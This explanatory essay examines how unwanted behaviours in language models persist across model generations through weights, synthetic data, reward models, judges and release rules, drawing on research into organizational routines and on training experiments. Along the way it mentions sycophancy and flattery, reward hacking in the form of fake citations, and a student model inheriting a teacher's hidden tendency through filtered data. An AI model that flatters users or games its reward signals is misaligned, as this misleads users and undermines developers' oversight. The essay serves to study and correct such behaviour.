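# How unwanted behaviors persist in AI development pipelines after every model is replaced

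## What changes and what stays when a new model is trained

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers replace them often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's test results, is dated 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later. Google releases new models at least as often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash to May, July and August 2026. Each model in such a series is one model generation.

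Some unwanted behaviors outlast the model in which they first appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly harmless case in which the company's models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. When a company replaces its model, it can keep the same development pipeline, the repeated steps by which it produces training data, trains a model, scores it and decides whether to release it. Researchers who study organizations have found something similar in workplaces, where an organizational routine, meaning an organization's learned capacity to repeat a pattern of action in a given context, can continue after every employee who started it has left.

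### From random numbers to a released product

Everything a model does depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them by pretraining on a very large body of text. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate", where the model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

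The first stage of training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. The stages that turn it into one are called post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes such methods as mostly harnessing what the first stage produced.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the base model to predict those responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trains and reviews ChatGPT, says the responses come from humans "or existing models". Training text produced by a model is called synthetic data. Through it, an older model can shape a newer one even if the two share no weights.

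People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, and preference optimization makes use of this. Workers see two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the better one; Anthropic hires crowd workers for the job through outside platforms. In the standard version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the developer then trains a reward model, a model that predicts these choices by giving each response a score r. A common formula puts the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

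1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the ranked responses themselves, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains. Developers can also save on human labor with a judge, a language model prompted to grade the outputs of other models. Judges scale well, but their biases may pass into the preference data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

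In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training material. It receives a prompt and produces a response or, in longer tasks, a whole series of actions; one such attempt is a rollout. Each rollout gets a score from one or more reward signals. A signal can come from a reward model, from a judge, from a program that checks whether code runs, or from users' thumbs-up clicks. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, user approval and fit with its written guidelines, and the result depends on the importance w that the company gives to each. Developers usually subtract a penalty as well, so that training maximizes the average of

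(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) − β × KL(model, reference model)

Here KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into nonsense that scores well. It also preserves the reference model's other behaviors, including unwanted ones, unless the reward for changing them outweighs the penalty.

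Training recipes differ between models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion tokens weighted toward science and reasoning, then on longer documents, and finally with the three kinds of post-training. The model's developers released weights from every major stage, which is rare. Outsiders can compare these saved versions to find the stage at which a behavior first appears.

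Before release, the developer tests the candidate. Staff use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring, to compare it with earlier models on skills such as mathematics or coding. In the procedure that OpenAI described in May 2025, experts also spent long sessions with each candidate, informally called "vibe checks", and other staff ran safety tests. A bad result on harm by malicious users could stop a launch. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch, which the company undertook to change. Staff then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Anthropic also draws on outside evaluators for its launch decisions. The last step is promotion, the decision that a candidate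 becomes the released model or the starting point for the next.

### What the developer keeps

A new training run changes the weights but can leave nearly everything else in the pipeline the same. The developer can reuse earlier models' responses and the prompts that produced them. The same reward models and judges can grade the new rollouts, and the same benchmarks can be used to test the finished candidate. Release criteria stay in force until somebody rewrites them. Written specifications of behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, apply to successive models. Retraining a model also doesn't change the habits of the staff who evaluate it. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had internalized the Model Spec and also relied on "judgment and taste".

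*Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that teams in production keep updating their preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. But each update builds on what was there before, so a small preference for some turn of phrase could remain in a reward model through many revisions aimed at other things.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much stays the same. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's system cards as they appear, found no meaningful differences between the newest training section and previous ones (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI uses the same wording to describe its specialized data-generating models in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is weak evidence of continuity, because the descriptions are only a few sentences long and a company could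 rebuild all its graders without changing a word of them.

### Three things "replacing the model" can mean

In the most thorough kind of replacement, the developer starts again from new random weights. GPT-6 Astra seems to be an example, since OpenAI says it is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) uses the same phrase. The new model inherits no weights from the old one, but it can be trained on text that the old one generated. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.2, it names GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family. A chain of models in which each produces training data for the next is a lineage, and a lineage can continue even when all the weights are replaced.

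These declarations exist because the European Union requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on a common template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assesses 80 of the summaries and reports vague and incomplete information in them. The phrase about prior models also does not show whether two released models were built from the same unreleased base.

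The developer can also take a fresh copy of the same base model and repeat only the post-training. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o seem to have worked this way. OpenAI counted five major updates in about a year, each with new post-training, and its description of post-training starts from "a pre-trained base model". It does not state that the base was identical each time, though the unchanged name suggests so. The new model starts with everything the base model learned in pretraining. Habits from the previous round of post-training are not in its weights, and can return only if the new round teaches them again. A new round can change a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's base models improved little at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He credits the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training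 and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The third possibility is to continue training the predecessor. The new model then starts with everything in the old weights, and a behavior persists unless the new training removes it. Google's Flash models may be an example. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists Gemini 3 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Flash. "Based on" could mean that training continued from the older model's weights, or that a new model learned from the older one's outputs. Either way, data passes between models within the family, since Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as a source of its own synthetic training data.

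A new model may be the old one trained further or one trained from new random weights, so knowing only that a model is new tells us little about how an unwanted behavior persisted. If developers trained the old model further, its weights are the likely source of the behavior. If they started from new random weights, the behavior must have come from something else.

### Five possible carriers

A carrier is whatever brings a behavior from one model generation to the next. Suppose a chatbot ends every answer by offering further help that nobody asked for, and its successor does the same. This could happen in at least five ways.

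- Weights: the developer trains the successor onward from the old model, on data that contains few examples either way, and the offers simply continue.
- Predecessor data: the developer starts from random weights but fine-tunes on 200,000 sample answers from the old model, most of which end with the offer.
- Scoring rule: the developer discards the old weights and the old answers but keeps a reward model that scores an answer slightly higher when it closes with an offer.
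- Release rule: training yields six candidates, two of them free of the habit, and the company promotes the one whose test users send the most follow-up messages, which is one that makes offers.
- Outside world: the developer rebuilds every part of its pipeline and then pretrains on web pages full of customer-service replies that end in just this way.

All five carriers look the same from the outside, but they need different fixes, and fixing the wrong one achieves nothing. A behavior can also spread from one carrier to another. If a scoring rule favors some phrase, rollouts fill up with it, and if the developer reuses those rollouts as fine-tuning data, the data can carry the phrase even after somebody corrects the scoring rule. When two carriers are each enough to sustain a behavior, removing either one will look like a failure because the other remains. Developers therefore need to work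 out which carrier, or which set of them, must change to stop a behavior from returning.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and they differ considerably in what they can establish. The theory of organizational routines describes in detail how a pattern can outlast the people who perform it, but a theory about firms can't show that any of those mechanisms operates in a training pipeline. In a participant replacement experiment, researchers swap the members of a small group for newcomers one by one. If the group's practice survives the last swap, no original member can be carrying it. But the newcomers learn by watching and talking to their colleagues, and language models pick up habits by other means. Field studies follow real organizations over months or years, where money and authority are at stake, but researchers have less control because several things change at once.

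Experiments on models give more direct evidence. A researcher can hold the starting weights fixed and vary only the data, or show a judge two answers that differ in a single feature. Such experiments can prove that a carrier is sufficient under the conditions tested, but not that the same carrier operated at a particular company. Records of released models can establish that a behavior came back in practice, but they rarely isolate the reason, because successive releases differ in many ways and the developer chooses what to publish. Attempts at repair provide the most direct test. If a team changes one carrier and the behavior stays away through later generations, that is strong evidence that the carrier mattered. However, teams in a hurry tend to change several carriers at once, and then even a successful repair doesn't show which one was responsible.

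## What organizational routines research says about persistence

A bank can replace all its tellers over a decade and still clear checks the same way. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which a routine can outlast the people who perform it. They developed the theory for factories, armies and government offices, so each mechanism needs to be checked before anyone applies it to a development pipeline.

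### Lessons without their history

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviews research on how organizations learn from experience. In their account, an organization turns inferences about its past into routines, which include rules, procedures, conventions, strategies and technologies, along with the beliefs that support them. Its members tend to look for the routine that fits a situation more than they calculate the consequences of each option. Routines do not depend on the particular people who carry them out, and they can survive "considerable turnover in individual actors".

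People who follow a routine can apply the lesson of a past event without knowing about the event. Suppose an office requires a second signature on every invoice above $5,000 because a clerk once committed fraud. Newcomers learn the rule but may never hear about the clerk. If the company later adopts a payment system that makes the fraud impossible, the office may have nobody left who knows that the second signature is no longer needed.

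Hodgson (2004), in *The Concept of a Routine*, retells a military example from the historian Elting Morison. A time-and-motion expert watching film of motorized artillery crews in the Second World War couldn't explain why the men paused for three seconds before firing. An old soldier explained that crews once had to hold and calm the horses that pulled the guns just before each shot, and the pause had continued after the horses were gone. This anecdote can't show how common such leftovers are.

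A routine lasts only if the people who know it pass it on to the people who don't. Levitt and March mention written rules, word of mouth and apprenticeship as ways to do this, and they say the transfer is often fairly straightforward. Police recruits, for example, mostly come to act and think like police officers, even where this differs from what drew them to the job. But organizations can also lose routines when many newcomers arrive at once, when new members also belong to a profession with strong norms of its own, or when head office has little control over a distant branch.

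An organization can also keep a poor routine while trying to learn from its results. One way this happens is the competency trap. People get better at whatever procedure they use, so their results depend on both how good the procedure is and how much they have practiced it. If they happen to start with an inferior procedure, it can keep producing better results than a superior one that nobody has practiced.

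Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Levitt and March give the standard learning curve from aircraft manufacturing, in which the labor cost of the nth airframe is roughly

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe and a is a constant that sets how fast the cost falls. Suppose a is one third and an office has used its old procedure 1,000 times. If the first use cost 100, the thousandth costs 10. A new procedure starts at 50, and is half as expensive as the old one at every level of experience. On its tenth use it still costs about 23, more than twice what the office now pays, and it doesn't draw level until the 125th. An office that tries it ten times and compares the bills will go back to the old way.

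Levitt and March's examples of the competency trap are the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine. They expect people to avoid the trap when the new procedure is much better than the old one, or when people learn the new one quickly. But learning quickly which procedure to favor makes the trap more likely, because people commit to one before they have practiced the alternatives enough.

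Superstitious learning is a different problem, in which people feel sure they have learned what works but are wrong about what caused the result. Levitt and March expect this when success hardly depends on what anyone does. In very good times almost any routine meets the target, so the organization credits whatever it was doing, and nearly arbitrary early choices become fixed. The organization keeps switching routines in very bad times because nothing works. If managers keep resetting the target to roughly current performance, beating it is also nearly a matter of luck.

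Levitt and March also warn against frequent small changes. Each change alters the situation before anyone has seen enough results to understand the previous change, so the likely outcome is random drift.

### A capacity that can lie idle

Levitt and March's list of routines is so broad that it is hard to say what it excludes. Becker (2004) reviewed the literature in *Organizational routines* and found that researchers still differed on what routines are and what effect they have.

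In August 1995 seven researchers spent four days at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico trying to clear this up. Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues (1996) published the discussion as *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations*, and marked the points on which they disagreed. The definition they debated describes a routine as "an executable capability for repeated performance in some context", which an organization has learned "in response to selective pressures". Its four main terms need some explanation:

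- A capability is a stored capacity to produce a sequence of actions, such as a crew's ability to assemble an engine.
- The context includes tools and the layout of the workplace, which supply part of the memory. A worker who sees the next machine in the line doesn't have to remember what comes next.
- "Learned" excludes anything done only once. It covers changes in staff or training as well as individual skill, and even the automatic tuning of a computer program.
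- Selective pressures are whatever makes the sequence more or less likely to happen again. Some participants gave priority to mental effort, while others thought that incentives, status and culture mattered just as much.

The definition fits a computer program as well as a factory crew, which the group saw as an advantage.

The group also asked where a routine is stored between performances. It may be in people's memories, a team's special vocabulary, tools and software, archives and staff rotations, or stories shared across the organization. Each place has its own weaknesses. People forget theories sooner than skills, so an assembly sequence should be more stable than a shared view of the market's direction. A change of supplier can also alter a routine unexpectedly if the old tool held part of the memory and its supposed equivalent does not.

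Much of the research on routines goes back to Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which compared routines to genes. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, find three roles for routines in the book. As genes, routines determine which firms survive. As memory, they hold an organization's knowledge, because the organization remembers by doing. They also serve as truces between people whose interests conflict. If two departments fought over who approves a budget before settling on a procedure, changing the procedure means having the fight again, which can be enough to keep an inefficient step in place.

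The comparison with genes provides three useful terms. Replication is the copying of a routine or behavior from one carrier, site or model generation to the next. A mutation is a change, intended or not, that enters during copying and carries over to later copies. Selection is the part of change that occurs because people or scoring systems favor some variants over others.

Hodgson accepts the comparison but thinks Nelson and Winter used "routine" in two senses. They likened a routine to a computer program, but also used the word for the repeated activity that such a program produces. Hodgson argues that it should refer only to the stored capacity. In his example of a firm where everybody works from nine to five, nobody performs the routines in the evening, but they still exist because the same people can start them again in the morning when the usual cues appear. Aristotle had made the same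 point about a builder, who doesn't lose the art of building each time he stops work. Hodgson also describes a firm that always sets its prices by adding 20 percent to its costs. Its prices vary with its costs, while the rule stays the same.

In Hodgson's account, the capacity rests on individual habits, and one person's action triggers the next person's habit. When somebody leaves, the replacement may have to learn the habits the rest of the group relies on, and cues from colleagues and equipment help the replacement learn them.

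An unwanted behavior can disappear from one model release while the pipeline keeps the capacity to produce it under the right prompts or with the right mix of data. It is also a mistake to assume that when a behavior continues, something inside the organization must be sustaining it. In the Santa Fe discussion, Winter warned against this assumption with the example of a chameleon, whose color looks like a fixed trait until the animal moves to a different background.

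### Routines that change as people perform them

Older work mostly treated routines as a source of stability. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, argued that they also have great potential for change. Feldman and Pentland (2003) developed this into a theory in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*. They distinguish the ostensive aspect of a routine, the general idea people have of it ("how we hire here"), from the performative aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. People use the idea to guide what they do and to account for it afterwards, and what they do creates, maintains and modifies the idea. If three managers in a row skip the second interview because they are busy, the staff may come to think of hiring as a process with one interview.

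Managers write manuals and checklists to shape routines, but people often do something different. Cohen and colleagues mention the labor tactic of working to rule, in which employees can bring an organization to a halt by following its official procedures exactly. One participant at Santa Fe asked how often new chief executives rewrite procedures only to find people doing the same things under new names. A revised specification of model behavior at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that the training or grading has changed.

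The research that grew out of these ideas is called routine dynamics. In *Beyond Routines as Things*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016) describe routines as stable only "for now" and as taking work to keep stable. A routine can vary each time people perform it, and they may keep a variation because it is more effective, but also because it is easier, more familiar or more fun, or because it suits whoever manages the routine. But variation need not lead to lasting change. *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines* draws on observation inside a high-tech manufacturer to explain why a routine can persist even though people perform it flexibly.

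*What Is Routine Dynamics?*, a chapter by Feldman and colleagues, describes another line of research that followed Nelson and Winter more closely. Researchers in this line study how bundles of routines affect a firm's performance, and they assume that people execute the routines as designed. Both views are useful here because development pipelines contain both fixed steps and steps that require judgment. A program that checks whether code runs does so the same way every time, but the experts who try out a candidate model before release have to decide anew for each model what a good answer feels like.

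### Inertia and copying

Routine inertia is the tendency of a routine to continue after the reasons for it have gone, or after someone has tried to change it. Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained inertia as a result of selection in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that selection favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. Both require a stable structure, which is hard to change. According to Hodgson, they argued in a later book that organizations have only a limited capacity to change their routines, and that the mix of routines in an industry changes mainly because some organizations fail and others survive. Hodgson regards the durability of routines as an open question.

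If Hannan and Freeman are right, a bad routine can last as long as the organization does well for other reasons. The same could happen with AI models. When a company selects the candidate model that is best at coding, it also selects that model's other behaviors, including some that nobody measured.

Inertia can sometimes help an organization adapt. In *Inertia in Routines*, Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016) built a simple theoretical model of an organization as a set of interdependent routines that adapts to its environment. In the model, slower change in individual routines can alter the order in which changes take effect, and the new order sometimes leads to a better result.

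An invented example shows how inertia can help. An organization has two routines, A and B, and its performance is 5. Changing only A would raise performance to 6, and changing only B would raise it to 7, but the changes clash, so making both would lower it to 4. The organization accepts a change only if performance improves. Normally it changes A first, reaches 6 and stops, because changing B as well or undoing the change to A would lower performance. If inertia delays the change to A, the organization changes B first and reaches 7. Yi and colleagues present inertia as a potentially useful source of variation. Their result comes from a model, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it operates in real firms.

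Organizations also copy routines from one another or between their own sites. They can try to copy a routine exactly, including the details nobody understands, because any detail might matter. Or they can adapt the general idea to local conditions. Adapting the routine might have removed the gunners' pause, which exact copying would have kept, but a team that adapts freely could just as easily remove a step that prevents accidents.

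Even when people try to copy a routine exactly, they adapt it somewhat. One of the Santa Fe participants described how companies spread what they call best practice. Staff first need a language for describing the successful routine. They then produce flow charts and other documents, which the new site has to turn back into practice, creating a new routine suited to its setting. On this view, companies transfer a description of the routine. Two other participants, Giovanni Dosi and Luigi Marengo, replied that companies are still copying the routine itself, and that the descriptions may not last as long as the practices. Feldman and colleagues, in *Beyond Routines as Things*, lean toward the view that routines are re-created, and note that doing the same thing can take more effort than doing something different. Hodgson adds that organizations are probably worse at imitation than individuals,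 who had millions of years to evolve the ability.

### An argument for inertia in AI behavior

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), an essay by James Tillman for the research organization Forethought, makes an argument about AI that overlaps with much of this. It concerns written specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies present these documents as provisional, and OpenAI intends its Model Spec to apply no more than three months ahead. Tillman nevertheless thinks the behavior they describe will strongly influence much more powerful models, and he gives four reasons.

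Direct inertia occurs when behavior passes from one model to the next without anyone deciding that it should. Companies probably run their models on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful attempts and train later models on them. Tillman points to experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's tendency even though the researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on it. This is a reply to the objection that developers select the attempts for being correct and can easily track and replace the small part of the data concerned with values. Models may also learn from what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT", although post-training could weaken that effect considerably.

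Institutional inertia comes from the company. Lawyers, researchers, executives and others had to agree on the existing document, and getting them to agree again takes time. Teams may have optimized their training pipelines for it. The company has seen how the current behavior works out over billions of interactions, while new behavior could fail in unexpected ways. The people who wrote the document may also be proud of it. Tillman thinks this inertia would matter most if AI systems began to improve weekly, because staff under that much pressure would be tempted to pass on the existing rules as a safe default.

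User and developer inertia arises because people get used to how a model behaves, which made it hard for OpenAI to drop GPT-4o. Other companies also build software that relies on a model's behavior, such as its refusal to help with obviously harmful requests. Tillman compares this behavior to web servers' error codes, which are very hard to change because so much software depends on them. This inertia applies only to existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may be still to come.

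Norm-setting inertia depends on public expectations. If it is widely known that chatbots treat political parties impartially, a company that releases a partisan one risks protests and lost customers.

Experiments support part of Tillman's case for direct inertia, but the rest of the evidence is mostly general knowledge of large companies and comparisons with other technology. Tillman expects direct inertia to be fairly easy to overcome when a behavior is well defined and easy to notice, since developers can create training data against it. Abstract attitudes and goals that require a lot of coherence could be much harder to change quickly.

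The essay is also of limited use here because it is mostly about behavior that developers chose deliberately, and an unwanted habit seldom has a written rule behind it. Nobody had to negotiate for the habit, and presumably nobody is proud of it. Public expectations will often help to remove it, as they would with a partisan chatbot. The remaining reasons for it to persist are direct inertia, the cost of rebuilding a pipeline, and users who have come to like it. The users are perhaps the most awkward of these, because a developer that relies on their ratings could steadily receive ratings that favor a habit it wants to remove.

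### Applying the theory to a development pipeline

The comparison with organizations works best for graders and datasets that developers reuse without knowing their history. A preference dataset can record that a worker chose response A over response B without recording why. Perhaps developers had told workers to reward friendliness because an earlier model was curt. Two years later, another team may apply a reward model trained on those choices to a model that is already too friendly, knowing no more about the reward model's origins than the expert knew about the gunners' pause.

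Competency traps also seem likely. Over many runs, a team adjusts its prompts, training settings and penalty strengths to suit one reward model. A better reward model may well do worse in its first few runs because the team hasn't yet adjusted anything to suit it. Tillman suspects something similar about written specifications. Anthropic's rely more on character and OpenAI's more on rules, and either company might find it hard to switch.

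The conditions for superstitious learning are present too. Models are improving rapidly from one generation to the next, so AI developers are in what Levitt and March would call very good times. When a new model does better than the old one, everything that went into it can seem to have helped, including a step that contributed nothing or made the model slightly more flattering. A developer can check by training one model with the step and another without it, but this is expensive at full scale. Frequent releases add to the difficulty. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that it had limited time to learn from each update before the next one changed the model again.

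Levitt and March also observed that part of what an organization learns from others is an echo of its own earlier knowledge. A developer that pretrains on web pages full of its old chatbot's answers is in a similar position. If other companies have trained on those answers too, their models' output may look like independent support for a style that all of them got from that chatbot.

Levitt and March argued that computers make it easier to retrieve a routine reliably, but reduce the accidental experiments that come from retrieving it unreliably. A human grader in an unusual mood will sometimes reward an unusual answer, while an automated judge with a fixed prompt will tend to apply much the same preferences a million times. Algorithms meant to help an organization adapt don't always do so. Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser (2022), in *Algorithmic routines and dynamic inertia*, studied the credit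 rating agency Moody's, which failed to adapt to substantial changes in its environment.

The idea of selection may fit AI better than it fits firms. Cohen and colleagues saw a difficulty in applying it to organizations, which lack the population of directly competing action sequences that biology might lead one to expect. Model training often has such a population. Rollouts for the same prompt compete for reward, and finished candidates compete for promotion. A small bias in the scores can have a large effect when a pipeline applies it many times.

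The comparison is weaker in other places, first because a model is both a participant and a product. Employees carry out a routine to make something else, such as a car. A model that grades answers or writes training data resembles an employee, and replacing it is something like staff turnover. The model that the company releases is closer to the car. A dented mold is enough to explain why a factory's doors have the same dent every year. The theory of routines is more useful for explaining why the factory hasn't replaced the mold, or why the dent is still there after all the staff have changed.

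Turnover also works differently in AI pipelines. Employees usually leave a few at a time, and those who stay can teach the newcomers. Levitt and March thought routines were at risk when too many people arrived at once, and a developer can replace every copy of a judge model in an afternoon. But a retired model can still influence new ones, because the developer has its answers on file and can train on them.

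Code and data can be copied exactly, unlike the routines of human organizations. A team that reuses a scoring program gets an identical program, but that doesn't guarantee the same result. If a developer keeps the prompt for its judge but runs it on a newer model, the new judge may interpret "helpful" more generously than the old one did. In Hodgson's terms, the capacity to grade belongs to the prompt and the model in combination, so comparing only the old and new prompts would not reveal the change.

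The greatest difference may be how quickly people can change a step. A hospital that changes how its nurses hand over patients has to retrain the nurses, whereas an engineer can edit a scoring rule and have it in use by the next morning. This removes much of the difficulty that keeps routines in place in other organizations, and it is consistent with Tillman's view that easily noticed behaviors may be easy to reverse. The engineer still has to know which rule to edit, however, and the decision to edit it can be slow. If one team wanted a warmer chatbot and another wanted a more accurate one, the current weights on the reward signals may be a truce between them, and changing the weights would reopen the dispute.

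## How to tell whether a behavior belongs to the procedure or to the model

The procedure is everything in the development pipeline except the weights that training starts from. It includes stored data, graders, training settings and release rules. A behavior belongs to the procedure to the extent that it returns when developers run the same procedure from different starting weights, and disappears when they run a different procedure from the same weights. A behavior can belong partly to the procedure and partly to the model, and a developer with enough computing power can measure how much it belongs to each.

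### Four training runs

Suppose the chatbot that makes unrequested offers of help ends 40% of its answers with one. Its developer trains four models, one for each combination of old or new starting weights and old or new procedure. The invented numbers below show the percentage of each model's answers that end with an offer in five clear-cut cases.

| What sustains the habit | Old weights, old procedure | New weights, old procedure | Old weights, new procedure | New weights, new procedure |
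|---|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure | 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| The starting weights | 40 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Both together | 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either one alone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Something else | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the behavior comes from the procedure, it will persist when the starting weights are replaced and disappear when the procedure is replaced. If it comes from the starting weights, the opposite will happen.

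The weights and the procedure can also interact, so that the effect of changing one depends on whether the other has changed. A habit may need both the old weights and the old procedure, for instance because a grader can reward offers only if the model already makes some. Changing either one then ends the habit. If either one alone can sustain the habit, the team has to change both.

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of trials that test two treatments at once, gives the standard arithmetic for such tables. The procedure's average effect is the mean of its effect with the old weights and its effect with the new ones, and the interaction is half the difference between the two. If the habit needs both the old procedure and the old weights, the old procedure adds 38 points with the old weights and none with the new.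 If either is enough, it adds none with the old weights and 38 with the new. The average effect is 19 points in both cases, but the interaction is +19 in the first and −19 in the second. A team that looks only at averages therefore can't tell whether it has to change both the procedure and the weights or just one.

If all four runs show the habit, the cause may be outside the pipeline, and user taste is a likely candidate. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how users of the image generator Midjourney get four pictures for each request and choose one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains on it also gets the users' taste. Another possibility is that the old and new procedures share the part that causes the habit. For example, a team that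 rewrites its prompts but keeps its reward model may have left the cause in place.

The test identifies what to change, which may not be where the habit began. If users like offers of help and the developer trains on their ratings, dropping the ratings could end the habit. The test would then assign the habit to the procedure, even though it came from the users' preferences. The result also depends on where the test takes training to start. If a base model learned a habit from web pages, a test that covers only post-training assigns the habit to the starting weights, while a test that starts from random weights assigns it to the procedure, which then includes those pages.

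### Experiments that cross weights with procedures

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used the four-way design to study cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. They fine-tuned two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. For each of 32 biases, they compared each model's answers with and without the misleading element in the prompt.

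The bias patterns grouped by pretrained model more than by dataset. On a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. On two biases where the original fine-tuned models leaned in opposite directions, most of the new models kept the direction of their pretrained model.

By this test, the biases belong mainly to the starting weights, though 0.104 still indicates weak grouping. The method may also have favored that result, because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights frozen. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned. Both comparisons swapped only the instruction data, so they don't show what swapping a reward model or judge would do.

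Other behaviors seem to depend more on post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that most base models rarely follow the cues that sway their post-trained versions. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of one Llama base model, each with different post-training. When the versions replied to forum comments written by Meta's version, they hedged in 20% to 40% of their replies, depending on the version. The researchers detected hedges with a word list that agreed only moderately with a judge's labels. Because all four versions share a base, the comparison shows that the procedure matters for hedging, but not how much of the habit would appear if the same procedure were applied to another base.

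The same training can also change two models by very different amounts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model on arithmetic, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. They used stored responses from each version and assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers were right. Within each set of responses, both models received identical responses and rewards. With the earlier version's responses, the later version gained an average of 4.5 percentage points and the earlier version gained 0.6. With the later version's responses, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The later version's advantage was therefore 3.9 points with the first set and 10.8 with the second, which is an interaction between the model being trained and the source of the responses.

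Each of these averages covers 16 runs, and a single run can account for most of a change. In the group that gained 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5% to 80%, which contributed about 4.2 of those points. A developer who trained each combination only once could have reached very different conclusions depending on which runs they happened to get.

An outside cause can also look like an interaction between the procedure and the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of math problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also finds that random rewards on a few math prompts help Qwen and damage OLMo 3, and attributes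 this to Qwen's existing bias toward correct math reasoning.

But *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly made problems. These experiments measure skill at arithmetic, and an unwanted habit may not respond in the same way.

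Outsiders can seldom run the test on commercial models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that closed models come without their base versions, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the model itself. The study instead uses open models saved at four stages of training. But these models come from only two base model families, each with its own post-training recipe, and nobody has tested either family with the other's recipe. A commercial developer could test all four combinations of base model and recipe on its own models, at least at small scale.

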